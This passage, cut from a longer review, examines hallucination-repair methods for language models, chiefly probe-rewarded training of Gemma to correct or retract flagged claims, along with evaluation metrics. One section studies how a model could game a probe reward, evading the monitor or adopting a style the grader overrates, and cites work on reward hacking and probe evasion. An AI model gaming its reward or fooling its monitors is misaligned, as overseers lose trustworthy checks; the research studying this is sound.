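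*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) helps explain why the penalty is needed. It studies training in which an answer nobody checks, such as "I don't know", gets a reward of $b$, and an attempt that passes a check gets $r$. If attempts pass with probability $p$, the model should keep attempting when $pr/b > 1$, and otherwise it tends to settle on the safe answer. The probes do check retractions, but a similar comparison applies. With Gemini's success rates in place of probe scores, the untrained Gemma would get an average reward of about 0.69 × 0.65 = 0.45 for a retraction and about 0.15 for a correction, so the ratio of correction to retraction is 0.33, well below 1.

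Early in training, the model retracted far more errors than it fixed. After 60 of the 360 steps, it properly retracted 50% of the errors that the monitoring caught, and it fixed fewer than 3% of them. By the end, it retracted 36% and fixed 16.5%.

### Where the 58% comes from

The researchers tested the system on 999 prompts held out from training, which ask for as many specific details as possible. The original Gemma averaged 17.5 errors per answer, among about 64 claims. For each flagged claim, the trained model wrote 32 replies. The software took the most common of the three choices, then kept the reply with the highest probe score for that choice.

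Prasad and colleagues divide the 58% reduction into three parts. Ten percentage points come from the trained model writing fewer false claims even without monitoring, 35 from fewer errors in the text that follows an inserted correction or retraction, and 13 from resolving individual errors.

They also report that monitoring caught 56% of the errors with a precision of 0.85, and that the system fixed 22% of the caught errors, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Because these percentages have different denominators, the table converts the paper's detailed results, averaged over three runs, to numbers per 100 errors in the original model's unmonitored answers. Replies are inserted into the text in every column.

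| Per 100 original errors | Untrained model, one reply | Trained model, one reply | Trained model, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 74 | 55 | 55 |
| Missed by monitoring | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| Caught and fixed | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Caught and retracted | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Caught but mishandled | 36 | 14 | 13 |
| Correct claims altered | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors left | 69 | 43 | 42 |

Training reduces the 100 errors to 90, and inserting the replies reduces them to 55. Monitoring catches 31 of these 55, which is the reported 56%. The system fixes 18 of the 31 but also makes 5 correct claims wrong, for a net reduction of 13. The remaining 42 errors are the 24 it missed, the 13 it caught but did not fix, and the 5 it introduced.

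Writing 32 replies instead of one lowers the total by only about one error. It mostly helps by turning a few retractions into corrections.

With best-of-32 selection, the trained model never maintained a correct claim that the probe had wrongly flagged, so the damage rate was 100% by the paper's count. The untrained model maintained 38% of such claims. The change isn't surprising, since the rules reward only corrections and retractions. The system still removes more errors than it adds because it flags only about 2% of the correct claims. By the earlier formula, the same rates would add more errors than they remove if fewer than about 5% of claims were wrong. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a possible remedy. It also trains a model to revise its work after a detector's feedback, but its reward discourages changes that make a correct answer wrong.

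### Why the later text improves

The largest part of the reduction comes from text the system didn't repair. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, gives two possible reasons. Correcting an early error may prevent later claims that would have built on it, or the inserted replies may make the model more careful in general.

The untrained model's results favour the second reason. The model fixed or properly retracted only 21% of the errors that monitoring caught, yet it still wrote about a quarter fewer errors. If this drop came mainly from preventing follow-on errors, such poor repairs should have helped much less. Zhao, Liu and colleagues' experiment also supports the second reason, because the errors they planted barely affected the later text.

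If so, reminders to be careful might work without a detector. Inserting expressions of doubt at random places would test this, but the published comparisons don't include that test. They do show that locating the errors isn't enough to explain the result, since under the same monitoring the trained model wrote 55 errors and the untrained model wrote 74.

Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate graded examples instead of earning rewards. They trained Gemma on the data they had used for the two reward probes. With monitoring and inserted replies, errors fell by 39%, compared with 31% for the untrained model. The training didn't reduce errors in unmonitored text. The model properly retracted about three times as many errors as it fixed. This comparison used only one run.

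### What counts as a fix

The 58% reduction includes retracted errors, even though the false claims remain in the text. Counting them is reasonable if the reader needs a warning, but less so if the reader needs the correct fact. If only the fixes counted, the reduction would be 47%, and the 7 fixes barely outnumber the 5 correct claims that the system altered.

Prasad and colleagues print 20 randomly chosen repairs with Gemini's verdicts. Seven are fixes, four are proper retractions, eight are mishandled, and one alters a correct claim. None of the seven fixes replaces a wrong name or date with the right one. In one, the model had cited a 1984 book called *Machine learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The correction says that no such book exists and that Valiant published this work in research papers, which is true but doesn't give the reader the right reference. Specific replacements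 may be more common than this sample of 20 suggests.

In four of the mishandled cases, the model retracted something true. In one, it had invented details about the parties in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case about taxing stock dividends, and its retraction suggested that the case didn't exist. The flag covered the whole claim, and the model withdrew the wrong part. In the Varnholt sentence, the equivalent mistake would be to respond to a flag on "Danish botanist born in Aarhus" by doubting that she was a botanist.

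### Probe scores, verbal grades and searches

Gemma could also grade its own replies in words, on a scale from 1 to 10. To compare these grades with the probes, the researchers had the untrained model write 256 replies per flagged claim, then used each method to select one.

| Selection method | Fixed | Properly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, no selection | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Best of 256 by Gemma's verbal grade | 6% | 16% | 22% |
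| Best of 256 by probe score | 14% | 20% | 34% |

The model often wrote a good correction among its 256 replies but couldn't identify it when asked. Probes that read the same model's activations found more of the good corrections, though they had the advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's verbal grades as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more. They considered the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method.

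The probes are also much cheaper than searching. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading every reply with Gemini over 300 training steps would have cost $344,064 in search fees, at $35 per thousand searches. The probes cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less. That figure leaves out the cost of training the two reward probes, for which Gemini graded about 660,000 replies. At the same price, grading those replies would add about $23,000, making the probes about 13 times cheaper than searching for a single training run. The ratio would rise towards 90 if later runs reused the probes.

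### One grader for labels and results

Gemini supplied the labels for all four probes, found the errors in the test answers, and graded the repairs. If it wrongly marks an obscure but true fact as unsupported, a probe may learn to flag similar facts, the model may learn to retract them, and Gemini may count the retractions as successes.

The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches. They don't report how often they agreed with Gemini, so the check doesn't show how large the problem is. A similar labelling system from Obeso and colleagues wrongly flagged many correct entities.

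The test procedure also favours the monitoring slightly. When the probe flags a claim that matches no error on Gemini's list, Gemini checks the claim again and can reclassify it as an error. It doesn't recheck flags that match the list, so the second check can only raise the precision.

These problems affect the absolute numbers more than the comparisons. The same grader judged the trained and untrained models, so the drop from 69 remaining errors to 42 is probably at least partly real. But training rewarded the model for replies that Gemini was likely to approve, and a second grader from another company would help show how much of the improvement is specific to Gemini.

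### Can a model learn to satisfy the probe?

A model trained on a probe's score might learn to raise the score without becoming more accurate. It could change its activations so that the probe misreads them, or write in a style that the probe rates too highly. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises this objection to Goodfire's wider programme, arguing that optimising a model against a tool for reading its activations eventually degrades the tool.

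Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire reply that the probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can affect the reward only through the text it writes, not by changing its own activations. After training, they also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations, and selection worked just as well. The system fixed or retracted about 55% of the caught errors either way. They concede that this might change with further training.

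The frozen copy doesn't prevent the model from learning a misleading style. The best evidence that the model didn't learn one is that Gemini's verdicts improved along with the probe scores. With one reply per flag, the share of caught errors that were fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52% during training. But the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts, so a style that Gemini overrates would pass both tests. Denying a claim and then adding a safe general statement could be such a style.

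*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, shows that training a model on a probe's score can make it less accurate. A model with 0.5 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles, and a probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing the best of 16 solutions by probe score raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Using the score as the training reward lowered accuracy by 22 to 25 points, because the model learned stylistic features that had correlated with correct answers. Multiplying the score by the result of an exact check prevented this collapse.

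Prasad and colleagues had no exact check but did have other safeguards, including the verbal judgements of readability and a penalty for drifting from the original model. Their model was also 24 times larger. It isn't clear which of these differences prevented a collapse. Probe rewards seem safer when the true answer is also available. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a forum post, reports an increase from 64% to 83% on school mathematics after adding rewards from internal features to a reward for correct answers.

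In November 2026, Goodfire researchers returned to the question in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They tested internal rewards on harmful answers and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. For harmful answers, a reward from a frozen copy worked better than probes updated throughout training, and it left the trained model easier to monitor. For reward hacking, letting the training signal flow through the probe's score badly damaged the original detector, though a newly fitted probe could still read the activations. The researchers acknowledge that a model can learn to evade a probe even when the training signal doesn't flow through its score. Their experiments support using a frozen copy as a precaution but don't test factual accuracy.

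Even a probe that keeps working after training is limited reassurance, because the model's answers can still get worse. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, training made the model give the answer that was rewarded without a check, even where that answer was wrong. A probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from the activations.

### Stopping or deleting instead

A system can also abandon an answer that a probe flags. When Obeso and colleagues tested this on short questions, they lost about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who want help as well as accuracy. The loss depends on the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy had a nearly perfect one, and their model was 98% accurate on the half of the puzzles it still answered, so it kept most of its correct answers.

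Stopping a long text at the first flag would leave very little of it, because the untrained Gemma's answers contain about 12 flags each. Deleting the flagged claims is a more useful comparison. The paper doesn't test this, but we can estimate the result from its detection rates. Of every 100 errors in the untrained model's answers, monitoring catches 62. Deleting all flagged claims would leave 38 errors, compared with 42 for the trained system, and would remove about 7 correct claims, less than 3% of the total. This estimate assumes the software can cut each claim without damaging the sentence around it.

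So the case for training depends on the value of the information it keeps. The trained system turns 7 of the 100 errors into correct statements and alerts the reader to 11 more. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* points out that corrections and abstentions can both raise measured accuracy, but the resulting accuracies have different denominators. Here, about 13% of the remaining claims would be wrong after deletion and about 12% after repair.

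A model can also keep its answer but express doubt. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction in a model's activations that controls how much doubt its wording expresses. They computed it by taking the average activations for questions the model answered with doubt and subtracting the average for questions it answered confidently. They then adjust the activations along this direction so that the wording better matches the semantic entropy of the model's answers.

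With Llama-3.1-8B, confidently worded errors fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of answers, averaged over three sets of short questions. Most of this reduction came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Only 3.4% of answers were errors that the model now worded with doubt. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, a much smaller loss than Obeso and colleagues found, although the questions and models were different.

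## What repair does to fluency, length and meaning

A repair can remove an error and still leave the text clumsy, less informative or about the wrong subject. Error counts don't measure this damage, so researchers also measure fluency, similarity to a human-written text, the amount of content, and how much of the original remains. All of these measures have faults. Perplexity, one of the easiest to compute, is close to useless for evaluating methods that act on token probabilities.

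### Why perplexity is circular here

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity is 1 if the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, so people often use perplexity as a stand-in for fluency.

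A method that replaces improbable tokens lowers perplexity by construction, whether or not the text reads better. CoBa is the clearest case because it backs up whenever a token's probability is below a threshold. With Liu and colleagues' threshold of 0.2, every token CoBa accepts after the first has a negative log-probability of at most 1.61. Excluding the first token, a summary that passes the test therefore can't have a perplexity above 5 under the model that wrote it, and a low value would show only that CoBa had applied its threshold.

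A correct repair can also raise perplexity. The Varnholt sentence has a perplexity of 1.42 with "Aarhus" and 1.47 with "Odense", because the model gave Odense, the true city, a lower probability. The model often assigns low probability to facts that come from a web search, so perplexity favours resampling over looking things up. Computing perplexity with a different model makes the test less circular, but models trained on similar text tend to assign high probability to the same words.

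The measure makes more sense for correcting grammar, because a good grammatical edit should make a sentence more predictable. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (2026) computes a fluency score, such as perplexity, for a sentence with all its edits and again with one edit left out. The difference shows how much that edit matters. A good factual edit can make a sentence less predictable, so the same calculation would count changing "Aarhus" to "Odense" as harmful.

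Penalizing uncertainty can make text less fluent, even when a model's less uncertain sentences tend to be more fluent. Xiao and Wang had people rate sentences that a model had written from tables. The raters found all of the 5% of sentences with the lowest average uncertainty fluent, compared with 46% of those with the highest. Yet the share of fluent sentences fell from 92% without a penalty on uncertainty to 83% with a moderate penalty and 73% with a stronger one.

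With 100 sentences per setting, chance is unlikely to explain this 19-point fall. The two comparisons use slightly different signals, because the penalty applied only to disagreement among the five copies of the model. But the reversal probably occurs because sentences with low uncertainty before any penalty are mostly easy ones, whereas the penalty pushes the model away from the wording it would otherwise produce in difficult ones.

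### Judging the edit and not the sentence

A fair test compares a sentence's fluency before and after the edit, because a careful editor who changes only the city will leave an awkward sentence awkward. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate task, in which an edit passes if it fits its sentence without adding errors. The study compares several ways to check this, including counting grammatical errors before and after, asking a language model whether the new version is at least as fluent, and training a classifier on pairs of sentences. An error count should catch an edit that replaces all of "born in Aarhus" with "Odense", leaving "a Danish botanist Odense".

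Resampling can cause such errors if the software bans the words it has deleted. Suppose it deletes "a town in Jutland" and bans all four words. The new phrase then can't contain "a" or "in", though neither was wrong. Wu and colleagues report that such bans often made the text disfluent, but they don't give a measurement. CoBa also bans tokens, but only after the exact text that preceded them, so "a" can still appear elsewhere in the summary.

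Rong and colleagues had GPT-4o and human experts rate answers on a broader set of seven qualities, including clarity and logical coherence. Methods that search among candidate answers preserved clarity and coherence but did less well on grounding in the evidence. Methods that intervene at a finer level during decoding improved grounding but reduced language quality. OmniConfess, which rewrites short spans after the answer is complete, had the highest overall score.

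Its advantage was mainly factual. It beat the strongest competitor by 18.3 points on expressing uncertainty appropriately, 6.9 on correctness and 5.4 on grounding, but the paper describes its clarity and coherence only as competitive. An overall score that includes correctness can rise even if the writing gets slightly worse, so the separate ratings are more useful for judging side effects on the writing.

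### Similarity to a reference summary

Summarisation researchers often compare a generated summary with a reference summary from the dataset. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore compares the tokens' embeddings, so synonyms can raise the score. BLEURT is a trained model that scores how well a text matches the reference. All three scores depend on both wording and content, so a fluent summary about a different part of the article can score badly.

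The table gives BLEURT scores for Flan-T5's summaries with and without CoBa. The distance test is the optional check that rejects words too far from anything in the source.

| Decoding | Articles | Without CoBa | CoBa | CoBa with distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Newsroom | 0.441 | 0.436 | 0.428 |
| | XSum | 0.540 | 0.541 | 0.548 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.388 | 0.382 | 0.383 |
| Nucleus sampling | Newsroom | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.423 |
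| | XSum | 0.459 | 0.527 | 0.534 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.370 | 0.379 | 0.379 |

With greedy decoding, CoBa had a small loss of 0.005 on Newsroom, a seventh of the gap between greedy decoding and sampling on the same articles. The distance test increased the loss to 0.013, more than a third of that gap.

As with AlignScore, CoBa's gains are larger with sampling than with greedy decoding mostly because they make up for the drop in score that sampling causes. On all three collections, sampling with CoBa still scored below greedy decoding without it.

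The distance test raised ROUGE-L on XSum from 0.422 to 0.462 but lowered it on Newsroom from 0.312 to 0.306. The small improvement on XSum is hard to interpret because the reference is the article's own first sentence. The dataset normally removes this sentence from the article, but Liu and colleagues put it back so that the model would have all the information. A summary that copied it would match the reference exactly, and the distance test favours words from the source.

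Lookahead, the slower method that drafts the rest of the summary before choosing a token, raised BLEURT on all three collections with greedy decoding. Summaries can therefore become more faithful without becoming less similar to the references, although the XSum result has the same problem with copying.

Liu and colleagues warn that these scores are weak evidence of quality. The CNN/Daily Mail references include bullet points and the Newsroom references include web-page metadata, and the researchers didn't train the models further to match either style. Human-written references can also contain facts that the article lacks, and leaving out such a fact makes a summary more faithful but less similar to the reference.

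### Length and the number of claims

A model can make fewer errors just by saying less, so several studies also check length. Flan-T5's summaries of Newsroom articles were about as long with CoBa as without it, so shorter summaries can't explain a drop in errors there. However, a text can lose content without getting shorter.

Xiao and Wang's image captions lost detail with little change in length. Under the strongest penalty on aleatoric uncertainty, the average caption grew from 9.31 to 9.43 words but the captions mentioned 41% fewer objects, partly because many had become generic, and a generic caption is about as long as a specific one. Under the strongest penalty on epistemic uncertainty, captions were 2% shorter and mentioned 11% fewer objects.

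In the table descriptions, the penalty also removed correct details. One sentence generated without the penalty gave an athlete's name and score and mentioned the Virgin Islands and the 2008 Olympics, but only the name and score remained under the strongest penalty. The share of descriptions that covered less than the human reference rose from 34% to 52%.

Counting correct content is therefore more informative than counting words. At its normal threshold, REVERSE had little effect on coverage of the objects in an image. Coverage rose from 53.1% to 54.8% with LLaVA-MORE, an 8-billion-parameter model, and fell from 51.7% to 51.5% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lowering the threshold tenfold cut LLaVA-MORE's coverage to 38.9%. It also cut LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy on visually hard questions to 18.7%, compared with 39.5% for the original model.

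Prasad and colleagues counted the checkable claims in long answers. Their trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so training didn't reduce errors by making the model generate fewer claims. The average fell to 59.1 when corrections and retractions were inserted into the text. The researchers think the insertions made the model more cautious. Another possible reason is that the insertions count towards the answer's maximum length and leave less room for new claims.

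The trained model with insertions made fewer claims than the original model, but its answers probably contained more correct information. Subtracting the false claims leaves about 46 per answer for the original model and 49.5 for the trained one, although some of these are claims that the grader couldn't decide. The count treats all claims alike, so it can't show whether the model dropped a minor detail or the main point.

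To check overall quality, the researchers had Gemini compare 999 pairs of answers from the original and trained models. It chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Gemini's instructions included accuracy as a criterion, yet the test showed no clear preference for the trained model's answers, which had about 10% fewer errors. The test may therefore also miss a small loss of clarity.

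The test also left out the inserted replies. In the full system, readers see about six corrections or retractions per answer, and the near-tie doesn't show how readable such text is.

The same researchers looked for damage to other abilities. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by one point or less, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. The testing software seems to have parsed many answers incorrectly, since the original model scored 23.3% on a mathematics benchmark for which Google reports 83.8%.

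### How much of the original survives

The system in *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) searches the web for evidence about a finished text and edits the parts that disagree with that evidence. The paper scores how much of the original text the edits preserve, as well as whether evidence supports the result, because an editor could otherwise make every sentence agree with a source by replacing the whole text with a copy of that source.

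The preservation score has two parts. Annotators first judge whether the new text $y$ completely keeps the intent of the original $x$, which gives 1 or 0. Software then computes the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $x$ into $y$. The score is

$$\text{Pres}(x,y) = \text{intent}(x,y) \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right).$$

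The sentence "Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist born in Aarhus" has 50 characters without the full stop. Five possible edits show what the distance part measures:

| Edit | Characters changed | Distance part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Aarhus" becomes "Odense" (correct) | 6 | 0.88 |
| "Aarhus" becomes "Aalborg" (also wrong) | 5 | 0.90 |
| "Aarhus" becomes "Denmark" (true but vague) | 7 | 0.86 |
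| Delete "born in Aarhus" | 15 | 0.70 |
| Insert "not" after "was" | 4 | 0.92 |

The edit that reverses the meaning gets the highest score, and the edit that introduces a new error scores higher than the one that gives the correct city. The distance can show whether an editor rewrote more than necessary, but evaluating the repair also requires the intent judgement and a separate accuracy test.

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two earlier systems on passages that the language model PaLM wrote to answer factual questions. EFEC is an editor trained on single sentences from Wikipedia, and LaMDA is a dialogue system that revises its replies after a search. Support is the percentage of sentences that human raters found fully backed by the collected evidence.

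| Editor | Support before | Support after | Intent kept | Distance part | Combined preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16% | 39.1% | 10.4% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26% | 39.6% | 21.1% |
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90% | 89.6% | 83.1% |

EFEC's output had the most support, partly because it dropped sentences, and one sentence is easier to support than several. EFEC would have ranked above RARR on support alone. However, RARR scores high on preservation partly because it rejects any single edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the text, much as CoBa's threshold guarantees a low perplexity.

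The researchers also edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence fully supported them, which preserved 88% of the text. RARR preserves a similar share, so most of its remaining shortfall is in how well the evidence supports the edited text.

Checking whether the evidence disagreed with the text before each edit helped RARR preserve the text. Without this check, RARR edited in response to every piece of evidence, and the distance part of its score fell by 6.5 to 8.2 points on three sets of texts. An automatic measure of support improved on only one of them. In one case, the evidence described ballast water only as a common route for invasive species, but the editor changed a sentence about starfish to say that they had arrived that way.

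RARR left alone 90% of the factual passages that already had nearly complete support. A more recent pipeline, from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), edited far more often. It was tested on answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked unsupported spans. It edited 98.1% of the 740 answers in which annotators had found a hallucination, and 83.5% of the 176 clean answers, in which they had found none. When it could only remove claims, it cut an average of 2.69 from each clean answer it edited.

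Some of these edits may not be damage. Before any repair, the three language models that served as judges labelled between 74.4% and 97.7% of the clean answers as hallucinated. Either the annotators missed many errors or the judges were too strict, and the experiment can't show which. Repairs that did more than remove text kept more of it, but they eliminated fewer of the hallucinations that the judges flagged.

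### Repairs that change the subject

Some repairs produce a true sentence that no longer answers the request. Varshney and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for an article about Harry S. Kennedy. It wrote that he was the 35th US president, and the repair, based on web search results, changed the name to John F. Kennedy. This made the sentence correct, but it was now about a different person. Since their method puts the repaired sentence back into the prompt, the following sentences could also be about the wrong man.

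Most of the measures in this section would not detect this problem. The sentence is fluent and as long as before, and it makes the same number of claims. Only 6 of its 116 characters changed, so the distance part of the preservation score is 0.95. The intent judgement would probably detect it, but that judgement requires a person who knows what the user asked for.

Varshney and colleagues argue that repairing each sentence before the model writes the next makes the whole text more coherent and fluent, because the model can take the correction into account, but they don't measure either quality.

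In an example from Gao and colleagues, a model reasoned that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. When PaLM answered yes/no questions using reasoning that RARR had edited, its accuracy fell by up to 2.6 points. Such contradictions may have contributed to the drop, although Gao and colleagues also suspect misleading search results. When PaLM took short factual answers from RARR's edited passages, accuracy rose by about 5%.

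Letting the model see the repairs can also disrupt the text it writes next. Prasad and colleagues found that about 3% of their long answers derailed after corrections or retractions had entered the text. One answer concerned *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. An early correction rightly withdrew a claim about a raid on a logging operation, but a later retraction said that the model didn't know of any such case. The model then kept making statements about the case and immediately retracting them.

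These failures usually began when an inserted reply near the start wrongly contradicted the premise of the user's question. An earlier version of the system also fell into loops because the probe flagged the text directly after each inserted reply. Adding line breaks after the replies stopped this. The researchers expect a stronger model, trained on texts that contain such replies, to avoid the remaining failures. An average error count can miss these failures, because an answer that retracts nearly everything may contain few false claims.
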